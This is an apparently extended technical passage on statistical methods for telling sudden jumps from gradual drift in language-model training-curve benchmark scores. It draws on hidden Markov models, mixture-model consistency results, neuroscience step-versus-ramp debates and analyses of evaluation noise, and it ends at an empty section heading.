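A model that allows for drift can miss small jumps. Without drift, longer flat stretches on either side of a jump make ever smaller jumps detectable. Romano and colleagues show that with any fixed amount of drift, longer stretches eventually stop helping. Scores from long before a possible jump are a poor guide to the level just before it, because the level may have wandered since then.

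Romano and colleagues estimate q from differences between scores that are k checkpoints apart. If the noise is independent, the variance of those differences is kq + 2v, so its slope in k gives q. This works for a level that wanders but fails on a straight ramp. On a ramp, the differences at each distance k are centred on ks, and the method measures their spread around their median. Their variance is therefore 2v at every distance, so the estimate of q is close to zero and the model again fits the ramp as a staircase.

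Their own simulations contain a similar failure. When the level followed a slow wave with no jumps, the method estimated zero drift in about half of the runs, and it reported more false jumps. In those cases it had treated the wave as correlated noise. They suggest ruling out correlated noise if the analyst knows that the noise is independent, but that wouldn't fix the failure on the straight ramp.

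### Regimes with their own trend

A random walk has no preferred direction, which makes it an awkward description of steady learning. A switching linear dynamical system gives each state a rule for how the series moves:

sₜ ~ π_{sₜ₋₁}

fₜ = A_{sₜ} fₜ₋₁ + ωₜ

yₜ = C_{sₜ} fₜ + εₜ

The hidden quantities in f might be the true score and its rate of change. The matrix A carries them forward one step, ω is drift, and C turns them into a measurement. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Fox et al., 2010) combined this design with the sticky prior, so the number of states has no limit.

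One state could hold the score constant and another could add 1 point per checkpoint. The 64-checkpoint ramp would then be one regime even with no drift, and a plateau followed by a ramp would be two. The hidden score carries over when the state changes, so a switch produces a trend break, which changes the rate of improvement without making the score jump. Representing a jump requires a state with a very large ω that lasts for a single step.

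These models still have the staircase problem, but in a different form. An S-shaped rise has no constant slope, so a model with straight-line states would cut it into several regimes with different slopes. Estimating the extra parameters also requires more data, and 27 tests of a training run don't provide much.

Pérez-Herrero, Félix and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Dynamical Clustering of Time Series*, used a related model to sort heartbeats by shape. Each cluster has its own linear dynamics, so its typical shape can change over a recording. On 48 half-hour recordings, their method produced 335 clusters, compared with 629 for an earlier method. Both methods matched the cardiologists' labels about equally well (97.1% purity). The methods differ in more than how they handle drift, so drift may not explain the whole reduction, but the size and direction of the reduction are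 similar to the result from the mice.

Pérez-Herrero and colleagues also show that a single regime can either drift or stay nearly fixed. One setting in their model controls how far a cluster evolves from beat to beat, and another controls how widely the beats scatter around it. They fitted the same 50 heartbeats twice, once allowing more evolution and once allowing more scatter. Both fits put every beat in one cluster, but the typical shape changed over time in the first fit, while in the second it stayed nearly fixed and the beats varied around it. An analyst who finds only one regime in a series of benchmark scores therefore still has to check whether the level moved.

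### From mice to benchmark scores

Each checkpoint could be treated as a session and each benchmark question as a trial. Each repeated Pythia run was tested 27 times, close to the average of 24 sessions per mouse. The logistic regression also suits benchmark answers, because they too are either right or wrong, and features such as a question's subject or the length of its answer could replace contrast. A model that uses individual answers can detect a change in which questions a network gets right, even if the network's total score stays the same.

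Another advantage of working in log-odds is that steady drift can produce an S-shaped curve in percentages. An analyst who applied one drift variance to the percentages themselves would be more likely to call the steep part of that curve a new regime.

The model should scale its drift variance with the gap between tests, which the mouse model doesn't do. The variance of a random walk grows in proportion to time, so a gap of 10,000 training steps should allow ten times the drift variance of a gap of 1,000, or about three times the typical change. If the variance is the same for every gap, the model will too readily classify slow drift across a long gap as a new regime, and a sudden change across a short gap as drift.

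A test of a checkpoint lacks the evidence that a mouse provides within a session. A mouse can switch between strategies several times in 600 trials, and the hidden Markov model learns about the states and their durations from those switches. A checkpoint is a frozen network, so the order of the test questions carries no information about its training. Thousands of questions measure each checkpoint precisely, but 27 tests still give only 26 intervals in which to detect a change.

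The value of 0.04 doesn't carry over either. It applies to mice, these four features and one session of practice. Bruijns and colleagues also had data from 154 animals when they chose it, whereas many benchmark series come from only one run. Even with several runs, an analyst should choose the drift variance by predicting whole held-out checkpoints, because holding out only some questions from a checkpoint has the same weakness as holding out only some trials from a session.

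It would be more informative to fit the model at many drift variances and report the value at which each boundary disappears. With noise of 2.5 and a penalty of 7, the boundary at a 20-point jump between two plateaus disappears when the drift variance q reaches about 24. If the same 20 points are spread evenly over four gaps between checkpoints, the last boundary disappears at about 2.9, and for the long ramp it disappears at 0.375. Differences this large don't depend on choosing a setting precisely.

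The model misses a small jump of 5 points between two plateaus once the drift variance reaches about 0.31, which is still too low to make the long ramp a single regime. With this much noise, no drift variance would both keep the ramp in one regime and detect the jump. The analyst would need either more questions per checkpoint, to reduce the noise, or a model whose states have their own trends.

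## Whether the number of regimes can be trusted

An analyst can find too many regimes even if the level never drifts and the noise is exactly normal. The clearest proof is for Dirichlet-process mixtures, which cluster scores without regard to time, but iHMMs also use the prior that causes the problem.

### Why one cluster becomes several

An estimate is consistent if it settles on the right answer as data accumulate. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) shows that the number of clusters inferred by a Dirichlet process mixture can be inconsistent in about the simplest possible case. All the data come from one bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the right answer is one cluster. The mixture uses bell curves with the correct standard deviation, and its prior for their means is also centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.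 The concentration parameter α is fixed at 1, though the proof extends to any other fixed value. As the number of observations grows, the posterior probability of one cluster goes to 0.

The main reason is that the prior favours lopsided splits. If a Dirichlet process divides n observations into two clusters, the probability that one has size a and the other n − a is proportional to 1/(a(n − a)). With 154 observations, there is a 41% chance that the smaller cluster has five members or fewer, and only a 13% chance that both have at least 50.

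For α = 1, the prior probability that all 154 observations share a cluster is 1/154, and the probability that exactly one of them splits off is 1/153. Splitting one off doesn't hurt the fit much either, because the new cluster can put its average close to its only member. In Miller and Harrison's example, all the ways of splitting off one observation therefore have, together, about the same posterior probability as a single cluster. The ways of splitting off two add about half as much, and the ways of splitting off three about a third:

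odds of two clusters against one ≈ α × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …)

The proof depends mainly on this approximation, which holds for small splits. The sum has no upper limit, so with enough observations the odds against a single cluster can exceed any number.

The sum grows very slowly, though. Its first five terms add up to 2.3. With α = 0.1, two clusters become as probable as one only when the sum reaches 10. That takes more than 12,000 terms, but a Pythia run has only 154 checkpoints. For series of that length, the analyst's choice of α matters far more than what happens in the limit.

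Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, extended the result to data from any finite number of components and to many shapes besides the bell curve. Their general conclusion is weaker, because the posterior probability of the right number doesn't approach 1 but needn't go to 0. They also attribute the problem to how people use these mixtures. A Dirichlet-process mixture can still estimate the overall distribution of the data very well, because a tiny extra cluster hardly changes it.

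### Three remedies

Many analysts give α a prior and estimate it along with everything else. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, proved that this can help, though Miller and Harrison had suspected it wouldn't. If the data come from a few components, the posterior for α shrinks towards 0 as observations accumulate, which makes extra clusters steadily less probable.

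Ascolani and colleagues' theorem has strict conditions. The components must have the shape the model assumes, and the theorem covers shapes with hard edges, such as a uniform distribution or a bell curve with its tails cut off. The components also can't overlap. If noise could be up to 10 points in either direction, any two levels would have to be more than 20 points apart. For ordinary bell curves, the researchers proved consistency only when every observation has the same value.

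The theorem also requires a tight enough prior on α. In the example with uniform distributions, a gamma prior needs a rate of at least 38, so if its shape parameter is 1, the average α is at most 0.026. The mouse study gave its concentration parameters gamma priors with a rate of 0.01, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its counts are right. The low rate doesn't show that they are wrong either, because the study's model is not a simple mixture and the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The penalty on one extra cluster also grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of observations, so going from 154 observations to 10,000 less than doubles it.

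Another approach is to let the extra clusters appear and remove them afterwards. Guha and colleagues' procedure merges small or nearly identical clusters in the posterior samples, and they proved that the remaining number is consistent. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues, 2022) extends the proof to several other priors. However, the merging threshold has to shrink at a rate that depends on the model. The theory gives a rate for bell-curve mixtures, but not the best threshold for 27 scores.

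Miller and Harrison recommend a third option: assume a finite number of components and put a prior on that number. If the components have the right shape, the posterior converges to the correct number under very general conditions. They found that the sampling algorithm is nearly identical to the one for a Dirichlet-process mixture, so this option is about as convenient to use.

### When the noise has the wrong shape

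That last guarantee fails if the assumed shape is even slightly wrong. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that the posterior probability of every finite number of components goes to 0 as data accumulate, so the estimated number keeps rising. If the analyst sets a maximum, the posterior typically settles on it. The proof covers finite mixtures with a prior on the number of components, under mild conditions that bell curves meet. Cai and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of Dirichlet-process mixtures.

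For example, suppose the noise in a series of scores follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. The best single bell curve then loses an average of 0.072 units of log-likelihood per observation relative to the true distribution. A mixture of bell curves can recover most of that loss, for instance with a narrow one for the peak and a wide one for the tails. With 27 scores the possible gain is about 2 units, less than the 7-unit penalty for an extra state in the ramp example. With 154 scores it is about 11 units, which may well outweigh the penalty for an extra component, although the noise has only one source.

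The noise in benchmark scores is unlikely to be exactly bell-shaped. Near 100% it is lopsided, because a score can fall a long way but can't rise much, and stray checkpoints give it heavy tails. Assuming the wrong shape for the noise matters more in longer series.

Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, examined how serious this inconsistency is for data sets of realistic size. They simulated 50 data sets of 500 points and 50 of 10,000, drawing points on a plane from four bell-shaped components, one of which supplied only 1% of the data. Their Dirichlet-process mixture had a prior on α, so the study doesn't test a fixed α.

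With the right component shape, the overestimates were modest. At 10,000 points, some posteriors for the Dirichlet-process mixture favoured more than four clusters, but the extra ones were small and varied from sample to sample. Some methods of condensing the samples into a single clustering gave four clusters for all 50 data sets.

Assuming the wrong cluster shape caused a larger error. One of the four components was a tilted ellipse, and when Chaumeny and colleagues fitted a model that allowed only untilted ellipses, the representative clustering usually had about seven clusters. In one example, four clusters together covered the tilted component. None of the methods for condensing the samples corrected the overcount.

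They found the same pattern in gene activity from 3,005 mouse cells of seven known types. With tilted ellipses allowed, the most probable number of clusters was eight for both the Dirichlet-process mixture and a finite mixture with a prior on the number of clusters. With only untilted ellipses, it was 18 for the Dirichlet-process mixture and 16 for the finite one. The choice of prior therefore mattered much less than the choice of shape. Different methods of condensing the samples also gave different results, ranging from 8 to 36 clusters for the Dirichlet-process mixture with tilted ellipses.

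Chaumeny and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that a wrong shape seems mainly to split real groups, because the results remain fairly easy to interpret. That is reasonable for cell types, since a biologist can merge two subgroups of the same type. It is less reassuring for a training run, where splitting a regime creates a false boundary that could be mistaken for a sudden gain.

### What the proofs say about hidden Markov models

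These theorems all concern mixtures, and much less is known about hidden Markov models. *Posterior consistency for nonparametric hidden Markov models with finite state space* (2013) gives consistency results for models whose emission distributions needn't belong to a standard family, and reports that very few Bayesian results of this kind existed at the time.

The most relevant theorem is in Gassiat and Rousseau's *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models* (2012). They fit a model with more states than necessary, discard states that the process hardly ever visits, and merge states whose emission distributions are nearly the same. They prove that the number of remaining states converges to the true number.

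The theorem assumes that every state can lead directly to every other, which is false for a training run that never returns to its early states. The theorem also assumes that the emission distributions have the right shape and that the analyst has capped the number of states at k. With the usual Dirichlet prior, the parameters for each row of the transition matrix must add up to more than k(k + d − 1), where d is the number of unknown parameters in each emission distribution. With a cap of 20 states and one unknown level per state, the sum must exceed 400. In the sticky example with α = 1 and κ = 9, the sum is 10. A prior that met the condition would carry as much weight as 400 observed transitions from each state, while a run tested 27 times has only 26 transitions in all.

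Gassiat and Rousseau need this condition because hidden Markov models have a problem that mixtures don't. A hidden Markov model with an extra state can imitate the data with a state that the process almost never leaves, and a prior with small parameters does little to rule this out. Gassiat and Rousseau show that in the simplest case, with one true state and two fitted ones, large prior parameters make the two fitted states almost identical instead of leaving one empty. An analyst who counts labels without comparing their levels would then report two states.

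None of this settles what happens in an iHMM, but stickiness should at least make tiny extra states rarer than in a mixture. With κ = 9, moving to a new state with a weight of 0.2 and immediately returning is about 2,100 times less probable than staying put for both steps. If the transition probabilities stay at their prior averages, all the ways of giving one interior checkpoint its own state in a steady series of 154 checkpoints would together have about 7% as much posterior probability as an unbroken regime. The corresponding figure for the mixture with α = 1 was about 100%. However, stickiness does not correct a wrong noise shape if the unusual scores come in runs.

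### Eight states or fifteen

Even with an ideal posterior, the analyst would still have to extract a number of regimes from it, which can take many decisions. In the mouse study, Bruijns and colleagues generally ran 16 chains of 48,000 samples for each animal, starting each chain from a different point and discarding its first 4,000 samples. They then checked whether the chains agreed using R-hat, a standard measure that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and is close to 1 if they match.

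The chains often disagreed. Bruijns and colleagues removed the most discordant ones, keeping at least eight, until R-hat fell below 1.05, and they excluded 12 animals for which it never did. This was a sensible way to find the main solutions, but it makes the final agreement weaker evidence, because they had selected the chains for agreeing.

Within a single chain, the sampler often moved all of one state's trials to another state in a few steps (label switching). State numbers are arbitrary, so Bruijns and colleagues recorded only which trials shared a state in each sample.

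For some animals, the samples also moved between several distinct solutions, or modes. An average of two modes might describe neither, so Bruijns and colleagues plotted the samples in three dimensions, picked out the densest regions by hand and analysed each region separately. The published states for such an animal therefore give one plausible account of its learning, and another account may have had considerable support.

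Within a mode, they grouped trials that had often shared a state. The number of states depended on how often was often enough. For one mouse, the results were:

| Share of samples in which trials must share a state | States | Trials covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 100% |
| 20% | 9 | 99.92% |
| 50% | 12 | 98.77% |
| 80% | 15 | 95.27% |

Bruijns and colleagues used the 5% criterion and describe the results as changing little over a wide range of thresholds. That is fair for the trials, since even the strictest criterion leaves fewer than 5% of them without a state, but the number of states nearly doubles. A reader could therefore rely on the large states to tell when this mouse changed its behaviour, but any count of its kinds of behaviour would depend on the threshold.

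For a training run, this is another reason to report boundary probabilities, which need no threshold for grouping, rather than the number of regimes.

### Do neurons step or ramp?

When each state has a constant level, the model places boundaries within gradual ramps as well as at sudden jumps. The analyst therefore also has to compare a model of sudden change with a model of gradual change. Neuroscientists have argued over a similar comparison for more than a decade.

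In some experiments on decision-making, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and decides which way most of them are going, while electrodes record neurons in the brain's lateral intraparietal area. Averaged over many decisions, the firing rate of such a neuron ramps up. This could happen because the neuron gradually accumulates evidence, or because its firing rate jumps at a different moment in each decision. For example, if the rate jumps from 10 to 40 spikes per second at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere within half a second, the average rises in a straight line over that half-second, even though the rate doesn't rise gradually in any single decision.

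Single decisions are hard to study because one neuron produces few spikes in so short a time. Pooling neurons that respond to the same part of the visual field would help, but *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains that these neurons don't sit together in this area, so researchers struggled to record many of them at once.

In 2015 Latimer and colleagues fitted a stepping model and a ramping model to the spikes of individual neurons in monkeys, and reported in *Science* that the stepping model described most of the neurons better. Shadlen and colleagues replied that this conclusion rested on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence. In 2019 Zoltowski, Latimer and others added a baseline firing rate to the ramping model and let its response flatten at high rates. It then accounted for about as many neurons as the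 stepping model. For many neurons, though, the fitted ramp included so much random movement that it differed little from a step. Similarly, a model of gradual gains in benchmark scores can mimic a sudden gain if its drift variance is too large.

In 2018, Chandrasekaran and colleagues described a more general problem, which they called brittleness. They simulated neurons that followed one theory but differed from its standard model in a minor way, such as in the distribution of the noise or in a parameter that changed over time. Model comparison could then favour the rival theory, because its model fitted the data better for reasons unrelated to stepping or ramping.

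Better measurements have since helped more than better model comparison. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded many neurons at once to study single decisions in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*. Talluri and Nienborg (2024) judge in a commentary, *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, that this work provides further support for a gradual, noisy accumulation of evidence. The finding supports ramping in the population as a whole, but it is weaker evidence that each neuron ramps, because the combined activity of neurons that step at different moments would also ramp. Similarly, a benchmark's total score can rise gradually even if performance on each item jumps.

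Economists know the opposite mistake, which is to take sudden changes for gradual ones. Some economic series seem to have "long memory", meaning that the influence of past values fades very slowly. In 2001 Diebold and Inoue showed that a series without long memory can easily appear to have it if the series occasionally switches between regimes. Suppose a series has a 1% chance at each observation of switching between two levels that are two noise standard deviations apart. If the observations were independent, the average of 100 of them would have 1% of the variance of a single observation. Here it has 29%, because long stretches share a level. An analyst who fitted only long-memory models would find slow, continuous change, and the fit might show no sign of a problem.

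### Measuring both error rates

The remedy for both mistakes is to find out how often the comparison goes wrong on series like the one at hand. A small case needs no simulation. Suppose six scores either climb evenly (25, 29, 33, 37, 41 and 45%) or step between the two levels that best imitate that climb (29, 29, 29, 41, 41 and 41%). If the analyst knows both curves and picks the closer one, the chance of an error is

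error rate = Φ(−D / 2σ)

where D is the square root of the summed squared differences between the curves, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point. Here D is 8. With σ at 5 points, the analyst mistakes the ramp for a step 21% of the time and the step for a ramp equally often. More tests across the same 20-point range help, and so does less noise:

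| Number of tests | Error rate, noise of 5 points | Error rate, noise of 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21% | 5.5% |
| 12 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 24 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 48 | 2% | under 0.01% |

These are the best rates anyone could achieve. A real analyst doesn't know the levels, the slope or the position of the step, and flexible models can imitate each other more closely than these two fixed curves do. The two error rates will usually differ as well, since one model may be more flexible than the other. Simulation can take all this into account:

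1. Fit a sudden model and a gradual model to the real series. The sudden model could be a sticky iHMM with flat states, and the gradual one a single state that drifts or a smooth curve suited to the metric. Score each by how well it predicts whole checkpoints left out of the fit, and record the difference between the scores.
2. Simulate several hundred series from each fitted model, with the same checkpoints, gaps and number of questions as the real series. Draw new parameter values from the posterior each time, so that the simulations reflect uncertainty about the size and position of any change.
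3. Fit both models to every simulated series and choose between them by the rule used for the real one. Any setting chosen from the real data, such as the drift variance, has to be chosen afresh each time.
4. Report the share of gradual series that the procedure called sudden and the share of sudden series that it called gradual.

An error rate of 5% estimated from 500 simulations of a model has a standard error of about one percentage point. For 1,000 benchmark series of 154 checkpoints each, running a 20-state model for 10,000 iterations takes about 600 billion multiplications in the forward passes, which a laptop can handle. Refitting the model with checkpoints left out multiplies the work.

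A verdict is stronger evidence when the error rates are lower. For the researcher who initially put the chance of a jump at 1 in 20, a verdict of "sudden" raises that chance to only about 17% if both error rates are 21%, but to about 47% if both are 5.5%.

The work on brittleness suggests repeating the simulations with features that neither model includes, such as heavy-tailed noise, an occasional stray checkpoint or noise that shrinks during training. If one such small change raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 30%, the original 5% was not realistic. The analyst should also compare the difference recorded in step 1 with the differences in the simulated series. If the recorded difference falls far outside both models' ranges, neither model describes the run well, and the error rates don't apply to it.

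## Noisy scores and differences between training runs

A realistic simulation needs realistic noise, and benchmark scores contain several kinds. The questions are only a sample of those that would test the same skill, and a model may answer a question differently on a second try. Scores also wobble between neighbouring checkpoints, and runs with different seeds turn out differently. For run r at checkpoint t,

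score = μₜ + b_{r,t} + q + w_{r,t} + a_{r,t}

Here μₜ is the average ability across seeds, b is this run's difference from that average, q is the error from the choice of questions, w is the wobble and a is the randomness of the answers. q has no subscripts because every checkpoint normally answers the same questions, so easy questions raise the whole curve without adding jumps. Treating q as constant is an approximation, because the score on a test with unusually many questions on one topic will also rise unusually far when the model learns that topic.

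### Questions and answers

If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error of a score is 3.5 percentage points for 200 questions and 1.6 for 1,000. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. In one of its examples, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so one third of the variance comes from the choice of questions and two thirds from the answers. Asking every question four times and averaging halves the total variance, but no number of repeats can remove the third that comes from the choice of questions.

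Many multiple-choice tests have no answer noise. The grader compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options, so repeating the test on a frozen checkpoint gives the same score. When the model writes out its answers, the noise can be large. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, warns that testing one model twice can give scores that differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

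The formula also assumes the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. Accounting for shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points in Miller's data.

The error from the choice of questions doesn't show in a training curve, because every point on the curve shares it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares two runs that started from the same checkpoint. Run B stayed ahead of run A throughout on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Wang resampled the tasks to test how much the lead depended on them. The lead was indistinguishable from noise when each run had its own sample, but it was 1.7 standard errors when both runs shared one. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the shared-sample figure to 3.5.

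An analyst can test a boundary by resampling the questions, rebuilding the series and refitting the model. The resampling has to keep related questions together. Suppose a jump of 7.5 points comes entirely from 15 near-identical questions out of 200. The jump would disappear from the roughly 37% of resampled tests that leave out that group.

Comparing individual answers can also strengthen evidence that looks weak. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's score on the pronoun test fell from 63.5% to 54.8%, a drop smaller than the two errors combined. Those percentages fit a test of 104 questions, with nine fewer correct answers after the drop. The totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction. If nine became wrong and none became right, chance would produce such a one-sided result only once in 256 times. If 29 became wrong and 20 became right, chance would produce a difference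 at least this large about one time in four.

### Wobble and seeds

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how much scores vary late in training. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, the score on ARC Challenge, a science exam, stayed within a range of 1.7 points. If the noise is normally distributed, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The standard error for an exam of this size is about 1.5 points, but much of it comes from the choice of questions, which was the same at every checkpoint.

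Some benchmarks have little statistical noise but a lot of wobble. Heineman and colleagues note this pattern in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. A slight change in how readily the model answers "yes" may change its answers to many questions at once.

They also compared the wobble with the largest gap in scores between any two of 25 models trained on different data. For models with 1 billion parameters, the gap was about 21 times the wobble on ARC Easy, a simpler version of the science exam, but only 1.2 times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A jump on GSM8K as large as the gap between the best and worst of these models could therefore be mistaken for noise.

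To study the effect of random seeds, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks whose scores fluctuated most at the end of a run also tended to have the largest differences between runs. A single run can therefore help identify the benchmarks that depend most on the seed, but it can't show whether its result is typical.

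The effect of the seed varies a lot. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model, but a spread of 1.6 points on one grammar test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports results from further training an existing model with different seeds. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar of ±3.4 points would suggest.

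In the repeated Pythia runs, van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds. The only outliers among the 50 runs were two 410-million-parameter models whose training loss spiked. But models with different seeds often gave different answers to the same question, so two runs can have the same score and get different questions right. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement reached about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then fell to about 0.5.

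### The smallest visible jump

How large must a jump be to show up between two checkpoints? Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference that a comparison will detect 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × standard error of the difference

If each checkpoint answers new questions, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score. If both answer the same questions, Wang found that it is usually about the same as for one score, because models of similar ability tend to find the same questions hard. Longer regimes also help. Averaging m checkpoints on each side of a boundary divides the independent noise by √m. At 50% accuracy, the smallest detectable jumps in percentage points are:

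| Checkpoints on each side | 200 new questions each time | Same 200 questions | 1,000 new questions each time | Same 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 9.9 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

These figures leave out the wobble, which extra questions can't reduce. They also apply only if the analyst already knows which gap between tests to check. Searching all 26 gaps in a series of 27 tests, with the same overall risk of a false alarm, raises the multiplier from 2.8 to about 3.9, and searching the 153 gaps in a full Pythia run raises it to about 4.4. The penalty of 7 for a new state in the ramp example is about as strict as the Pythia search, because it requires the averages on the two sides to differ by 3.7 standard errors.

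A small benchmark can detect much smaller differences between models if each model answers every problem many times. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 percentage points for an ordinary comparison to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

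### Scores stuck at zero

When a model's true success rate is less than one in the number of attempts, its most likely score is zero. Suppose that the rate grows tenfold between successive tests:

| True success rate | Chance of any success in 100 attempts | Chance of any success in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

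With 100 attempts per test, the scores would probably be close to 0, 0, 1 and 10%. These scores look like a plateau followed by a sudden rise, although the true success rate grew by the same factor each time. A score of 0 out of 100 is compatible with any true rate up to about 3%, so an iHMM can't recover the early growth from these scores. It would group the zeros into one state and place a boundary where successes became common enough to see.

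Running more attempts is a good way to check whether a boundary reflects the size of the test. It does if the boundary moves to an earlier checkpoint when the number of attempts rises from 100 to 10,000. A smoother metric can also help.

Floor effects matter most for very hard tasks, where each attempt is expensive and benchmarks are small. Wang points out that one success on an important unsolved problem would be convincing evidence by itself. Until a model solves one, a pass-or-fail test gives almost no information about whether it is getting closer.

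### Choosing an emission distribution

The natural emission distribution for a number of correct answers is the binomial:

P(y correct out of n) = C(n, y) × pʸ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ

C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose y questions out of n. The binomial has one unknown per state, the accuracy p, and assumes that each question is answered correctly with probability p, independently of the others. It works well for scores near 0 or 100%, where the noise should shrink. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points at 50% accuracy and 0.4 points at 98%. However, the binomial doesn't allow for any variation beyond this sampling noise.

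A beta-binomial distribution lets the accuracy vary between checkpoints in the same state, following a beta distribution (a flexible distribution for numbers between 0 and 1). The variance of the score becomes

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ sets the amount of extra variation and ρ = 0 gives back the binomial. A wobble of 1 point at 50% accuracy corresponds to ρ = 0.0004. With 1,000 questions, this raises the standard deviation from 1.6 to 1.9 points. With 10,000 questions, it raises it from 0.5 to 1.1, so a plain binomial would understate the noise by more than half. A larger test therefore makes the wrong choice of distribution more harmful.

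Real scores can also vary less than the binomial predicts, as they did on ARC Challenge, because some questions are easy for every checkpoint and others are always hard. Wang found that question-level accuracies often follow a beta distribution with many values near 0 and 1, which gives the answer noise only half the binomial variance. A binomial model would then overestimate the noise and could merge two real regimes. A beta-binomial can't correct this because it only adds variance.

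A Gaussian, or bell curve, can learn a larger or smaller noise level from the data. It works well for large tests with scores away from 0 and 100%, especially after the scores are converted to log-odds. It is risky for scores at the floor, because the variance of a state that covers several scores of exactly zero can shrink towards zero, making the likelihood enormous, unless the prior prevents this. A binomial or beta-binomial is safer for rare successes.

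Estimates of the noise level are often wrong. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Messing's paper, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), treats the prompt, the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and the AI judge as sources of error. Error that varies between checkpoints creates false boundaries if the hidden Markov model doesn't allow for it, but a fixed prompt creates none because it shifts the whole series.

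Suppose that the true level never changes and an analyst fixes the noise in advance. The chance that a boundary at one given place will overcome a penalty of 7 is then:

| Analyst's standard error | Chance of a false boundary at that place |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1 in 5,500 |
| 40% too small | 1 in 40 |
| 60% too small | 1 in 7 |

A run with 154 checkpoints has 153 points between checkpoints where a new state could begin, so false states are likely if the analyst underestimates the noise. Estimating the noise from a plateau at the end of the run helps, as long as the analyst allows for larger fluctuations earlier. In the Pythia runs, weight updates get smaller towards the end, so the last checkpoints are probably the steadiest.

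### How averaging hides jumps

Averaging several runs reduces noise but, as with the stepping neurons, can make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose ten runs each jump from 20% to 80%, the first between tests 1 and 2, the next between tests 2 and 3, and so on. The average score rises in a straight line, from 20% at test 1 to 26% at test 2, 32% at test 3 and eventually 80% at test 11, although no run ever scores between 20% and 80%. Adding more runs with evenly spread jumps would make the rise smoother.

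The spread between runs shows differences that the average hides. Halfway through, five of the ten runs are at 20% and five are at 80%, so their standard deviation is 30 points. If all ten were climbing together, their scores would differ only because of noise and small differences between seeds. A chart of average scores should therefore include the individual runs.

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did. In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam reported that the gradual learning curve for a group of animals came largely from averaging, and that most individual animals improved abruptly, at different times. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts that Estes had pointed out even earlier that an average curve could come from infinitely many kinds of individual curve.

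Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) write in *Slow or sudden* that averaging all the trials in a session can hide a rapid improvement within it. Heineman and colleagues found that averaging final checkpoints made small models slightly better at predicting which training data would suit a larger one. However, smoothing a training curve can also hide a jump, since a moving average over five checkpoints would spread it across several of them. A hidden Markov model avoids this by averaging only within a regime, provided it puts the boundaries in the right places.

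Moore and Kuchibhotla suggest lining up individual curves at the point where each animal reaches a fixed level of performance, then averaging them. For the ten runs above, this would recover the jump from 20% to 80%. With noisy scores, it can also create a false jump. If a score rises by 1 point per checkpoint with 5 points of noise, it will usually first cross the chosen level because of a lucky result, so averaging many such curves would produce a false jump of roughly 10 points at the crossing. Using half the questions to find the crossing and the other half to calculate the average removes most of this bias.

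Individual learning curves aren't always steps. Harris followed up the 2004 work of Gallistel and colleagues by fitting curves to data from individual rats as they learned to approach a food dispenser. The rats' responses often began after a delay and then increased relatively gradually. A model in which learning grows smoothly but affects behaviour only above a threshold fitted each rat's data just as well as the curve Gallistel and colleagues had suggested.

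### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

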